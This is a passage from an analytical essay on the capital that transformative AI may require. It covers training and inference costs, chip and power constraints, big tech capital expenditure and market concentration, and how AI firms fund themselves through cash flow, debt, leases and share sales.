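Potlogea and Ho also relaxed the assumptions about foresight and shared benefits. Assuming that developers capture only part of the value of their research barely changed the initial investment. Adding a 50 percent chance that AI can never automate more than 30 percent of tasks had a larger effect. With both changes, the initial investment fell from 24 percent of world output to about 15 percent, which is still far above actual spending. To explain the gap, they suggest that investors may fear regulation or taxes, or may see flaws in the model, but they say they can't identify the main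 cause. Epoch AI says the outputs are conditional on the model's assumptions and are not its own forecasts.

A more basic difficulty for the first premise is that GATE calculates how much it would be worth spending to get automation sooner, rather than how much automation requires. A planner who cared less about future consumption would spend less at the start and reach automation later.

### What one run leaves out

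In AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), a podcast interview, Cotra explained that she was estimating the cost of training one model that would be transformative if many copies of it were used everywhere. A developer also has to spend money beforehand to find out what to train, and someone has to pay for the copies afterwards.

Developing a model takes more computing than its final training run, because experiments, failed attempts, testing and later adjustments also use computing. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the total is 1.2 to 4 times the computing used in the final run. If the final run cost $1.4 billion, total computing would cost $1.7 billion to $5.6 billion. Cotra thought that complete projects in 2020 cost 10 to 100 times as much as their final runs, but expected the ratio to fall to between 2 and 10 as final runs became too expensive for developers to spend so many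 times more on the rest of the project.

Pay for research staff, including company shares, made up 29 to 49 percent of the development cost of the four models that Cottier and colleagues examined in detail. Electricity made up only 2 to 6 percent.

Buying the hardware for a training run can cost much more than the run itself. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware used to train GPT-4 cost $800 million to acquire. This is 20 times the amount they count towards the cost of the run, because the hardware kept most of its value afterwards. Finishing a run of 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP in 100 days would take about 29 million chips like the one in the example. Renting them would cost $139 billion, while buying them at $40,000 each would cost nearly $1.2 trillion, though newer chips would bring this down. A developer can rent only if someone else has already bought the chips and can find other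 customers for them after the run.

Running the finished system may cost more than everything before it. *GATE* assumes that AI doing the hardest tasks needs about 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP a year for each worker it replaces, based on an estimate of the brain's computation with some allowance for the brain's efficiency. At 7.2 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP per dollar, that is $1.4 million per worker per year. A million such workers would cost $1.4 trillion a year, ten times the cost of the 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP run. Karnofsky's longer definition requires AI to work at roughly the cost of human employees, so a system this expensive would not meet it until better chips or algorithms cut the cost at least tenfold. For the easiest tasks in *GATE*, the same calculation gives a fraction of a cent per worker per year.

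Laboratories reveal little about how they divide computing among research, final runs and customers, but OpenAI's total spending on computing can be roughly compared with the cost of a training run. Epoch AI cites media reports that the company spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, and testimony by its president, Greg Brockman, that it would spend $50 billion in 2026. If the wiki page is right that a model in the class of GPT-5 costs $500 million to $2 billion to train, one such run was 3 to 13 percent of the 2025 bill. If development takes four times as much computing as the final run, the top of Cottier and colleagues' range, developing one such model would account for at most half of the bill, and the rest would have gone to other models, longer-term research and customers. But at Cotra's ratio of 10, developing a model with a $2 billion final run would cost $20 billion, more than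 the whole bill, so the share spent on customers remains very uncertain.

Large technology companies split their computing between their AI laboratories and other uses. According to Epoch AI, Google says that about half of its machine-learning computing goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers as well as business users of Google's own models. Epoch's best guess is that Google DeepMind uses slightly under half of Google's total, including the computing that serves its models. By outside estimates from mid-2025, Meta used about half of its computing for frontier AI and half for the systems that choose posts and advertisements, but the company has since shifted towards frontier AI. Together, the five developers with the most computing probably used less than half of the world's AI chips at the end of 2025.

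A laboratory's annual computing bill is probably the best available guide to how much capital it needs, and for the leading laboratories that bill is now tens of billions of dollars. The cost of a single training run is too low an estimate, and the total capital expenditure of the laboratory's parent company or cloud provider is too high.

AI developers can cover part of that bill from revenue, because sales of one model help finance the next. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and that its spending on computing was expected to rise from about $3 billion in that quarter to $6 billion in the next. A laboratory growing this quickly can spend far more over several years than it holds at any one time. It must raise the difference between its costs and its revenue from outsiders, and that difference matters more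 for the first premise than total spending does. If customers stopped paying, the same programme would need far more outside capital.

### When chips and power run short before money does

At the end of 2025, the supply of chips limited very large runs, although the formula assumes that only money limits how many FLOP a developer can buy. Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips operating worldwide at that time were equivalent to about 16 million H100s. At 40 percent utilization, all of them together would need six months to complete a run of 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP. OpenAI's share, equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s, could complete a run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in 17 days but would need almost five years for 10<sup>29</sup>. However much it paid, a developer could not have completed the larger run within a year without taking most of the world's AI chips from other users.

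Scarcity also raises the price. The cost of renting AI chips rose about 30 percent in the early months of 2026, according to Epoch AI, which thinks the growth of OpenAI and Anthropic is the most likely reason. At $2.60 an hour, the $139 billion run would cost about $181 billion.

Spending more can only partly shorten the time it takes to add capacity. *GATE* cites a study of 635 chip factories, which found that they took between 1.6 and 2.2 years to go from construction to production, depending on the region. In *Tracking Trillions*, a Goldman Sachs analysis, Lee and Greenbaum (2026) list further delays from grid connections, permits, specialised labour, and equipment such as transformers and turbines. They expect these mostly to postpone projects rather than cancel them. But if enough projects stalled at once, investors might start to doubt the demand as well.

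Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates the size of the slowdown. It assumes that each tenfold increase in a laboratory's stock of computing adds a year to the time between deciding to invest and having the chips. On that assumption, a giant cluster expected around 2030 from simple extrapolation would arrive around 2035 instead. Laboratories could keep increasing the size of their training runs fivefold a year for another year or two by taking chips from other uses. Davidson's calculations follow the same pattern. Without any help from AI, effective compute in the largest run grows fivefold a year at first, but growth slows to about 2.5-fold a year once developers can no longer raise that run's share of the world's chips.

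The newest work suggests that money may soon be a limit as well. Epoch AI expects capital expenditure on AI to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, about 3 percent of American GDP. OpenAI has recently quadrupled its computing power each year while the world total has tripled, so it has needed a growing share of that total. Once the leading laboratories use most of the world's chips, they could keep quadrupling only if the industry more than doubled its spending every year. Spending would then rise from $1 trillion in 2027 to over $8 trillion in 2030. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI has already begun to accelerate economic growth dramatically.

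In that analysis, spending is an input that follows recent trends until the size of the economy limits it. If transformative AI needs much more computing than a few more years of spending growth can supply, developers will have to wait for better chips and algorithms, even if investors are willing to spend more. Progress could still continue, because even constant spending adds chips every year.

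### Adding up the years

The wiki page's totals for the industry are larger the longer transformative AI takes to arrive. The table below adds up the spending year by year from January 2024. For 2024, it uses GATE's estimate of $200 billion for major AI companies. For 2025, it uses $380 billion, which is near the middle of the range planned by the five large companies on the wiki page. For 2026, it uses Fitzgerald's figure of $515 billion for four companies over nine months, plus a fourth quarter in which they spend as much as in the third. The group of companies varies slightly from year to year, and the totals include all their capital expenditure, not only spending on AI.

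For later years I assume growth of 16 percent a year, the average rate between the first and last years of Lee and Greenbaum's baseline scenario. They derive that scenario from analysts' expectations of Nvidia's sales, so spending is an input there too, and the scenario does not depend on transformative AI.

| Transformative AI arrives at the end of | Capital expenditure that year | Running total |
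|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $0.20 trillion | $0.2 trillion |
| 2025 | $0.38 trillion | $0.6 trillion |
| 2026 | $0.73 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
| 2027 | $0.84 trillion | $2.1 trillion |
| 2028 | $0.98 trillion | $3.1 trillion |
| 2029 | $1.13 trillion | $4.3 trillion |
| 2030 | $1.31 trillion | $5.6 trillion |
| 2035 | $2.76 trillion | $16 trillion |

The longer transformative AI takes to arrive, the more the total depends on how fast spending grows. If spending stayed at its 2026 level, the total by the end of 2035 would be about $7.8 trillion, half as much. If spending kept growing at the 70 percent a year that Epoch AI reports for recent hyperscaler spending, the total would pass $10 trillion during 2030. Lee and Greenbaum's own total, which covers the whole industry and includes power, is $7.6 trillion for 2026 to 2031.

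Lee and Greenbaum think the useful life of AI chips, usually four to six years, affects the total more than anything else. To keep a fixed amount of computing running for twelve years, a company would buy chips three times if they lasted four years and twice if they lasted six. The extra purchase adds to the total without adding any capability.

Cheaper chips might not reduce the total. Lee and Greenbaum note that if demand is elastic, buyers respond to lower prices by using more computing, and their baseline is closer to that case. Better algorithms could have the same effect, because a developer that can train this year's model for a tenth of the price may spend the savings on a larger one.

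The first premise is therefore more plausible as a claim about reaching transformative AI soon than about reaching it at all. A developer trying to get there within the next few years, using today's methods, has to pay today's prices for chips, maintain a large research programme and serve enough customers to help finance it. Tens of billions of dollars a year looks like a realistic minimum for that, or hundreds of billions over several years. The premise is much weaker if transformative AI arrives later, because better chips and algorithms lower the price of a given training run every year, even as the industry's total spending keeps rising. If someone trained a transformative system in 2035 for $1 billion, using an algorithm nobody has thought of yet, the table would still show $16 trillion spent before it arrived.

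## How the spending is divided among firms

The second premise is that only a few organisations can assemble the capital transformative AI needs. A developer trying to move quickly probably needs at least tens of billions of dollars a year, and Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta each spend several times that. Their budgets are only indirect evidence for the premise, because other companies or governments might be able to invest as much but have chosen not to.

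### What the four largest spenders plan

Listed companies often give investors a forecast of the year's capital expenditure, known as guidance. Meta (2026) published its latest forecast with its third-quarter results in October. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports Amazon's and Microsoft's latest forecasts. Fitzgerald has collected Alphabet's, along with the forecasts from the start of the year.

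| Company | Forecast for 2026 at the start of the year | Forecast for 2026 in late October | Outlook beyond that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | About $220 billion | "Meaningfully more" in 2027 |
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion | A significant increase in 2027 |
| Microsoft | $140 billion or more (Fitzgerald's estimate) | About $170 billion | Over $50 billion in the last quarter of 2026, or more than $200 billion at an annual rate |
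| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion | 2027 budget unfinished, but "investing aggressively" |
| Total | $630 billion or more | $720–740 billion | |

All four firms expect to spend more in 2026 than was forecast in January. Fitzgerald made the January forecast for Microsoft, and the other three firms made their own. Amazon's 2026 figure is up from $128 billion in 2025, according to *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026).

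The companies measure capital spending slightly differently. Meta includes the principal it repays on finance leases, while Amazon's $220 billion is cash spending. Microsoft spent $39 billion on property and equipment in the third quarter, but its total capital expenditure was $45.2 billion, according to The Straits Times' *Microsoft beats expectations fuelled by Azure cloud business* (2026).

Investment analysts expect the growth to continue. Melissa Otto of S&P Global puts spending on technology infrastructure at $404 billion in 2025, $790 billion in 2026 and $1.2 trillion in 2027 (Gerut, 2026, *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*). Fitzgerald thinks the four companies alone will probably spend $1 trillion in 2027, unless the industry deliberately slows down. Companies can still revise their plans for 2027, and Meta has not yet settled its plans.

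Guidance also leaves out most of what a company has promised to pay later. According to Portfolio's *Óriási bejelentést tett a Meta* (2026), Meta's future spending commitments come to about $825 billion, nearly six times its capital expenditure for the year. They cover data centres, other AI infrastructure and computing that Meta will rent from cloud companies. The rent will mostly count as a running cost, so Meta's capital expenditure understates how much computing it is arranging to use.

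### How much of it is for AI

Amazon's $220 billion includes robots, semiconductors and satellites as well as data centres, and the other companies' budgets also cover more than AI. There are at least two rough ways to estimate how much of the spending goes to AI.

One way to estimate AI spending is to start from the Longterm Wiki page, which attributed 50 to 80 percent of large technology companies' capital expenditure to AI in 2025. Applying that share to $730 billion, the middle of the combined guidance, gives $365 billion to $584 billion.

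The other way to estimate the AI share is to look at growth. Fitzgerald notes that the four companies' spending in the third quarter equalled 84 percent of what they spent in all of 2024, so the 2024 total must have been about $250 billion. If they still spend that much on other things and everything above it goes to AI, the AI part is about $480 billion, or 66 percent. Much of the 2024 spending was already for AI, which biases this estimate down, and some of the growth since then has gone to other projects, which biases it up. For Amazon, at least, the growth is mainly in AI spending. Its purchases of property and equipment rose by $94.8 billion in the twelve months to September, which Amazon (2026) says "primarily reflects" AI investment.

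An estimate of about $500 billion, give or take $100 billion, is consistent with both methods. It also fits what the companies disclose about the composition of their spending:

- At Amazon, the cloud business received about 65 percent of capital expenditure in the third quarter. At that share it would get $143 billion of the year's $220 billion.
- S&P Global (2026) reports that Alphabet planned in July to put around 60 percent of its spending into servers, and the rest into data centres and networking.
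- Microsoft put around three-quarters of its third-quarter spending into what it calls short-lived assets, a category that includes memory chips and storage.

None of these categories matches AI spending exactly. They can include servers that host a shop's website, and Microsoft's category leaves out long-lived assets, such as buildings for AI chips.

The answer also depends on what "for AI" means. Meta chooses posts and advertisements for its users with a large AI model, built on the same kind of architecture as a chatbot. The chips that run this model belong in an estimate of the cost of AI in general, but they are mostly irrelevant to the cost of transformative AI. Leaving them out would bring the estimate well below $500 billion.

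### What the laboratories and other companies plan

OpenAI has reportedly projected that it will spend $856 billion on computing through 2030. If the projection starts in 2026 with the $50 billion OpenAI expected to spend that year, the company would have to average about $200 billion a year from 2027 to 2030, as much as Alphabet's capital expenditure this year. Spending would reach that average if it grew steadily by about 65 percent a year, which would bring it to about $370 billion in 2030. The projection does not commit OpenAI to this spending, and the company can abandon it if customers or investors don't provide the money.

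Laboratories and cloud companies often describe data centres by the electric power they can draw. OpenAI's capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 is in the "low double-digit" gigawatts. Some outside forecasters expect OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5 to 6 gigawatts each by the end of 2026.

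Anthropic's cloud bill for 2025 was reportedly just over 40 percent of OpenAI's $16 billion, or around $6.5 billion, and it expected to spend nearly as much in the second quarter of 2026 alone. In April 2026 it signed deals with Amazon and Google for several more gigawatts of computing capacity, and added CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI chips, as a supplier. It has also agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent computing from xAI, a competitor. The deal covers all of the Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, which is equivalent to about 300,000 H100 chips, and part of Colossus 2.

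xAI, now part of SpaceX, differs from the other two in owning most of the chips it uses. It aims to expand Colossus 2 to the equivalent of about 1.4 million H100s this year. At $40,000 each, the price of an H100, chips with that much computing power would cost $56 billion. The $278 billion that SpaceX reportedly plans to spend on Colossus in 2027 would therefore pay for an expansion several times larger, and would exceed Amazon's budget for this year. A figure that far out of line with the rest needs better confirmation than one news report.

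Oracle, the database company, has become a large builder of AI data centres. Murugaboopathy's total for the first nine months of 2026 includes Oracle, and the two totals that cover only the other four companies are about $42 billion and $60 billion lower, so Oracle's spending was probably in that range. Like CoreWeave, Oracle rents computing to AI developers, and Meta has signed large contracts with both.

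Chinese companies spend less than American ones, at least by their published plans. Alibaba said in February 2025 that it would invest at least 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, in cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. News reports in late 2025 said ByteDance planned capital expenditure of about 160 billion yuan, or $23 billion, for 2026. Both figures are old for this industry, and the American companies' plans have grown considerably since. New laboratories are smaller still. FutureSearch, an AI forecasting service, has a median estimate of 0.21 gigawatts in 2028 for Discovery Loop, which Jeff Dean helped to start after leaving Google.

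The four hyperscalers, Oracle, OpenAI and Anthropic each spend tens of billions of dollars a year. SpaceX probably does too, and ByteDance and Alibaba are at or near that level. This list includes both laboratories and cloud companies, although the laboratories' computing bills overlap with the cloud companies' capital expenditure. About ten companies is few by the standards of most industries, but more than twice the number usually mentioned in discussions of AI spending.

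### A concentration index for the four companies

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage share of the market. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and a market of a hundred equal firms scores 100. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so a market where one firm has 70 percent and three have 10 percent each scores 5,200, while a market of four equal firms scores 2,500.

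Using the midpoints of the October guidance as if they were sales in a market gives this result:

| Company | Midpoint | Share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | 30.1% | 908 |
| Alphabet | $200 billion | 27.4% | 751 |
| Microsoft | $170 billion | 23.3% | 542 |
| Meta | $140 billion | 19.2% | 368 |
| Total | $730 billion | 100% | about 2,570 |

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index of 2,570 is above the 1,800 threshold that the 2023 US merger guidelines use for a highly concentrated market. But the minimum for four firms is 2,500, so nearly all of the result comes from the decision to count four companies, and only about 70 points come from differences in their shares.

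Counting other companies lowers the index. If Otto's $790 billion is the total for 2026, the four companies account for 92 percent of it, and the index falls to about 2,190 if many small firms account for the rest, or 2,250 if one firm does. Epoch AI expects AI capital expenditure to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026. With that as the total, the four companies contribute only about 1,370 points, and the full index would be between that and 2,100. These comparisons are loose because the four companies' budgets include spending on things other than AI, and Epoch AI's figure is a rate rather than a total for the year. Even so, the choice of total can move the index across the antitrust agencies' line.

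A more basic problem is that market shares are calculated from sales, and not from costs such as capital expenditure. Meta, which has the smallest of the four budgets, has mostly used its own computing, while Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell theirs to outsiders. In the third quarter, Amazon's cloud business had revenue of $46 billion, Microsoft's Azure $33.2 billion and Google's cloud division $30.7 billion. An index of those three alone would be about 3,450, again barely above the three-firm minimum of 3,333.

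Owners also rent much of their capacity to other companies, including direct competitors. Amazon signed new cloud agreements with both Meta and OpenAI in the months before its October results. Alphabet told investors in July that it was using outside cloud capacity, at a higher cost, because it could not get enough of its own. A firm's share of capital expenditure is therefore a poor measure of its share of the computing used to train and run AI models.

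### Who makes, owns and uses the chips

The AI supply chain is most concentrated at its first stage, the design and manufacture of chips. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes nearly all of the most advanced AI processors, whoever designed them. Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips, and the main alternatives include Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium. According to *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026), Amazon intends to start selling Trainium outside its own cloud at the end of 2027. This could make chip design slightly more competitive without changing who manufactures the chips.

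Ownership of AI computing power is more dispersed. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 Google owned around a quarter of the world's total, more than any other company, and Meta owned roughly a tenth.

Estimating each firm's use of computing power is harder because the leading laboratories mostly rent it. Epoch AI estimates each developer's computing power separately, converts it to an equivalent number of H100s and divides by a world total.

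The world total is estimated from chip sales. Chip makers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, but chips take time to install. If they start running one quarter after they are sold, about 16 million were running by then. If they take two quarters, only about 12 million were. CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and had cut that to weeks by the end of the year, which suggests the shorter delay. But Nvidia may record a sale before the cloud company receives the chips, which would make the delay longer.

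Epoch AI converted OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre power into about 1.7 million H100s, up from around 400,000 a year earlier, using Nvidia's hardware specifications and assumptions about which chip generations OpenAI had. As a check, at an illustrative $2 an hour, OpenAI's $16 billion cloud bill would cover about 910,000 H100s for a year, which is a plausible average if the total grew from 400,000 to 1.7 million during that year.

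The estimate for Anthropic is less certain. It relies partly on an internal OpenAI memo that put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, and partly on an Amazon campus in Indiana that gave Anthropic the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s. The two Colossus sites account for most of xAI's total. For Google and Meta, Epoch AI assigns roughly half of the computing power each company owns to that company's AI lab.

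The shares below use the world total of 16 million.

| Developer | Equivalent in H100s, end of 2025 | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Just under 2 million | 12% |
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | 11% |
| Anthropic | 1 million or more | 6% or more |
| Meta's AI laboratory | About 0.9 million | 6% |
| xAI | 0.6–0.7 million | 4% |
| All five | About 6.2 million | 39% |

Epoch AI's own ranges are wider. It gives OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together 20 to 30 percent of the world total, depending on the installation delay, and the labs at Google and Meta about another 15 percent. Cloud companies also run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on their own chips for customers, which could add up to 5 percentage points. The sum is between 35 and 50 percent, so "probably under half" is fair. Epoch AI calls these estimates more tentative than its usual data work. It also knows little about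 how much frontier AI work Microsoft and Amazon do internally, and including that work might push the total above half.

Smaller developers of language models and companies running models that others have published probably use much of the rest. AI for images, biology, robotics and recommendations also uses chips.

By these figures, the use of computing is the least concentrated part of the chain. The five developers contribute only about 350 points to the index, and even if the remaining 61 percent belonged to users as large as Google DeepMind, the index would be about 1,100. If the market is limited to those five developers, the index is about 2,300. The higher figure is the relevant one if transformative AI will come from an existing frontier laboratory, and the lower one is relevant if any large holder of chips could switch to frontier AI.

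The last stage is frontier models, where the number of firms depends on how close to the best a model must be to count. Amazon's cloud service Bedrock sells models from OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, as well as two from Chinese developers, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.3. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, expects six to eight comparable frontier models to exist within two to three years, with most businesses using several. He has an interest in that outcome, since Bedrock sells many developers' models and does better when no single model dominates.

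| Stage | Leading firms | Approximate index |
|---|---|---|
| Chip manufacture | TSMC | Above 8,100 if TSMC makes more than 90 percent |
| Chip design | Nvidia, then Google and Amazon | Above 2,500 if Nvidia designs more than half |
| Ownership of chips | Google, about 25 percent; Meta, about 10 percent | At least 725, from those two alone |
| Use of chips | Google DeepMind and OpenAI, 11 to 12 percent each | 350 to 1,100 |
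| Frontier models | Six to eight developers, if Jassy is right | 1,250 to 1,670 if they are equal in size |

Only the rows for ownership and use are based on estimates of actual shares, and equally good models might not sell equally well. But the differences between the stages are large enough to hold even with rough inputs. For example, many firms can obtain some of the chips that only a few can make.

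Having more chips has not guaranteed better models. Meta owned more computing at the end of 2025 than OpenAI rented, but did not launch what it calls its first frontier model, Muse Wonder, until October 2026. Anthropic, which mostly rents its computing and had considerably less than OpenAI, was competing for the lead well before then.

### Why the leaders' share may rise

Epoch AI expects OpenAI and Anthropic to take a larger share of the world's computing power over the next few years. Both have recently added chips faster than the industry as a whole, and their revenue and fundraising let them outbid others for new capacity. Demand has also shifted towards the kind of model they make, particularly for writing software and for agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision.

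To show how quickly the share could change, Epoch AI supposes that the two companies start with 20 percent and quadruple their computing every year while the world total triples. Their share then grows by a third each year, doubling in two and a half years and reaching about 80 percent within five.

That result is very sensitive to the growth rate. If "low double-digit" means 12 gigawatts by the end of 2027, OpenAI's power capacity would multiply by about 2.5 each year from its 2025 level, instead of tripling as it did before. When capacity tripled, computing roughly quadrupled because chips also improved. With the same improvement in chips, 2.5 times the power would provide about 3.3 times the computing. If the world total triples each year, OpenAI's share of it would then grow by only 11 percent a year. Two companies growing at that pace would go from 20 percent of the total to about 34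 percent in five years.

Other developers could also slow the consolidation. Demand for open models from companies such as DeepSeek may be rising quickly, and anyone with suitable chips can run those models. Google and Meta can shift computing power from their other businesses to their AI labs without buying more chips, as Meta apparently began to do in late 2025.

Even if OpenAI and Anthropic end up using most of the world's AI computing, they will own little of it under their present arrangements. Use could become far more concentrated than it is today, but Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle and the specialist cloud companies would still own the chips.

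## Who supplies the money

Most of the capital for AI still comes from the ordinary customers of large technology companies, who pay for advertising, software, cloud computing and online shopping. A company that builds data centres from its own income does not need money from lenders or investors. But in the first nine months of 2026, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle together spent $556.9 billion on capital expenditure, slightly more than the $542.9 billion of cash their businesses generated, according to Murugaboopathy. OpenAI and Anthropic have always relied on investors. The second premise, that only a few organisations can assemble the capital, therefore depends partly on who is willing to lend to AI companies or buy their shares.

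### From profits to outside money

Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations generate, minus its capital expenditure. When it is positive, the company can pay dividends, buy back its own shares or save. When it is negative, the company has to draw on savings, borrow or sell shares. The five companies' combined free cash flow went from a surplus of $143.5 billion in the first nine months of 2025 to a deficit of $14 billion a year later. Their capital expenditure exceeded their operating cash flow for the first time in data going back to 2011, because it doubled while operating cash flow rose 29 percent.

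The companies also paid shareholders $50.6 billion in dividends and buybacks, so they needed about $65 billion from savings, borrowing and share sales. They would have needed far more if they had not cut buybacks from $81.8 billion to $13.6 billion, so shareholders in effect helped pay for the data centres by receiving less cash. Alphabet and Meta spent $66.5 billion on buybacks in the first nine months of 2025 and nothing in the same months of 2026.

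The pressure differs a lot between companies. In the third quarter, 鲍 reports, Microsoft had positive free cash flow of $18.6 billion, while Amazon, Alphabet and Meta had deficits of $33.5 billion, $9.1 billion and $2.1 billion. Together the four were about $26 billion short. Business Today's *AI boom's hidden bill* (2026) reports that the investment bank Jefferies forecast a $12 billion deficit for that quarter, after a $60 billion surplus in the last quarter of 2025. Some of the difference had little to do with data centres. Alphabet paid a $5.2 billion European Union fine and built up a stock of its own AI chips for sale. Late deliveries of computing capacity, however, increased Microsoft's surplus.

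Epoch AI projected that capital expenditure at the five hyperscalers would catch up with their operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout* reports that capital expenditure was growing about 70 percent a year and operating cash flow about 23 percent. If both trends continued, operating cash flow would cover 72 percent of capital expenditure one year after that point and 52 percent after two years. Epoch AI cautions that this is a simple extrapolation, and it leaves out the revenue that the new data centres may earn.

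Analysts expect a smaller gap. *AI investment boom puts Big Tech's free cash flow under pressure* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports consensus forecasts that the five companies will add $1.57 of annual capital expenditure between 2025 and 2027 for every extra dollar of operating cash flow. *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026* (Saxena, 2026) cites an equity analyst who thinks the four hyperscalers will spend $1.8 trillion through 2028 and need to get about a third of it from outside their operating cash flow. That total looks low, because their plans for 2026 and Fitzgerald's estimate for 2027 already add up to $1.7 trillion. The credit rating agency S&P Global expects Oracle, SpaceX and the four hyperscalers to have negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027, and to recover only by 2029.

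### Debt and leases

A company that borrows keeps its ownership unchanged but has to pay interest whether or not its AI investments succeed. In July, the rating agency Moody's put the direct debt of Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Oracle and CoreWeave at roughly $460 billion, according to The Daily Upside's *Meta, Microsoft and Amazon Test Limits of Investor Appetite for AI Spending* (2026). Moody's warned that the companies' spending plans could "threaten credit quality" but saw little immediate danger to the ratings of the four hyperscalers. They have borrowed heavily since, with Amazon raising $48.1 billion of long-term debt and Alphabet $29 billion in the third quarter alone.

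Rating agencies grade borrowers by how likely they are to repay. S&P's scale starts at AAA, and anything below BBB- is "junk", which many insurers and pension funds may hold only in limited amounts. In July S&P rated Microsoft AAA, Alphabet AA+ and Amazon AA (Quirke 2026, *Oracle Is One Step From Junk*). Meta is rated AA-, but in late October S&P changed its outlook to negative, which means a downgrade has become more likely. S&P thinks Meta has fewer ways than its peers to make money from AI. Even after a one-notch downgrade, Meta would be six notches above junk.

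Oracle is in a much weaker position. S&P cut its rating to BBB- in July, the last step above junk. Quirke reports that S&P admitted it had underestimated how much Oracle would have to invest, and that S&P now expects a free cash flow deficit of about $42 billion in the fiscal year ending in May 2027. S&P was also worried that OpenAI accounts for around half of Oracle's $638 billion in contracted future revenue. Moody's and Fitch rate Oracle one notch higher than S&P, but Moody's has a negative outlook.

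On 28 October, Oracle told investors that it would raise no more than $20 billion in new capital through its 2030 fiscal year. It raised the whole amount on 2 November, half in bonds and half in shares, according to The Daily Upside's *Oracle Raises Another $20 Billion in Debt and Equity*. At the end of August it already owed $125 billion, nearly twice its revenue for the previous fiscal year. Protos' *Nvidia’s bad news is even worse for Oracle* reports that Oracle sold bonds due in 2029 at a yield of 4.6 percent in February and 7 percent in November. The premium over US government bonds rose from 0.95 to 2.40 percentage points, so about 60 percent of the increase in yield came from lenders' view of Oracle and the rest from a general rise in interest rates.

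Lenders were still willing to lend to Oracle, however. Orders for the $10 billion of bonds peaked at $38 billion. A company whose credit rating has fallen a long way can still borrow if it pays higher interest.

Companies can lease chips instead of buying them. Business Standard's *Meta eyes record $97.5 billion equity raise to fund AI infrastructure push* (2026) reports that an affiliate of Apollo, an investment firm, will buy chips and servers and lease them to SpaceX, with principal payments of about $40 billion. In October, a group of banks and investors announced a $63 billion arrangement to buy Broadcom's AI chips and networking equipment and rent them to Anthropic, according to Exame's *Google, Nvidia, Microsoft e outras gigantes da tecnologia investem US$ 26 bi* (2026). Together, the two deals equal more than a fifth of the direct debt that Moody's counted at six companies.

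S&P Global's *Generative AI funding* (2026) warns that arrangements like these create "shadow balance sheets", large obligations that do not appear as ordinary debt in a company's accounts. Anyone who compares AI companies by their reported debt may therefore underestimate how much money outsiders have put at risk.

### Hyperscalers selling shares

A few years ago the largest technology companies had so much spare cash that they were buying back shares. In 2026 some of them sold new ones. Alphabet increased its share offerings to $84.75 billion in June, and in late October Meta announced a plan for $97.5 billion. Business Standard's figures show that the plan has three parts:

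- $25 billion of common stock, at $625 a share
- $12.5 billion of preferred stock, sold as 250 million depositary shares at $50 each
- up to $60 billion of new shares without votes, which Meta would sell gradually at market prices

Meta so far only intends to raise the $60 billion. Hoffman (2026) notes in *Meta announces $95B offering to fund AI* that Meta had created the non-voting shares only the week before. Meta does not expect them to start trading before early 2027 and has not settled the terms. Only $37.5 billion had a fixed price, about a quarter of this year's capital expenditure.

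SpaceX, the parent of xAI, made the largest sale. Its initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares on a stock exchange, raised $75 billion in June, and the total reached $86.2 billion after the banks used their option to sell extra shares. SpaceX's rockets and satellites also attract investors, so only part of that sum is an investment in AI.

### OpenAI's two rounds

OpenAI is not publicly traded, so it raises money from investors it chooses. In March 2026 it secured $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI valued at $1 trillion after record $157 billion funding round* reports (the headline is in Singapore dollars). Amazon pledged $50 billion, while Nvidia and SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, pledged $30 billion each. These three account for 90 percent of the round. Amazon and Nvidia are strategic investors, meaning they also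 do business with OpenAI. Amazon sells it cloud computing, and Nvidia makes the chips it uses.

The $122 billion is more than the cash OpenAI received. Amazon will pay $35 billion of its share only if OpenAI goes public or reaches artificial general intelligence, which leaves $87 billion without that condition. OpenAI has since put off its IPO until at least 2027.

Investors other than the three large ones contributed about $12 billion. Individuals supplied more than $3 billion of that through their banks. The remaining $9 billion or less came from many investors, including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the private equity firm TPG and the asset manager T. Rowe Price. Pension money reaches AI mostly through asset managers, bonds and listed shares, so its total contribution is hard to measure.

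Venture capital has become a small part of frontier funding. S&P Global estimates that AI companies received over $200 billion of investment in 2025, half of all technology funding. OpenAI's March round alone was equal to about 60 percent of that AI investment. Venture firms can still finance a new laboratory, but they cannot cover the computing costs of a leading one.

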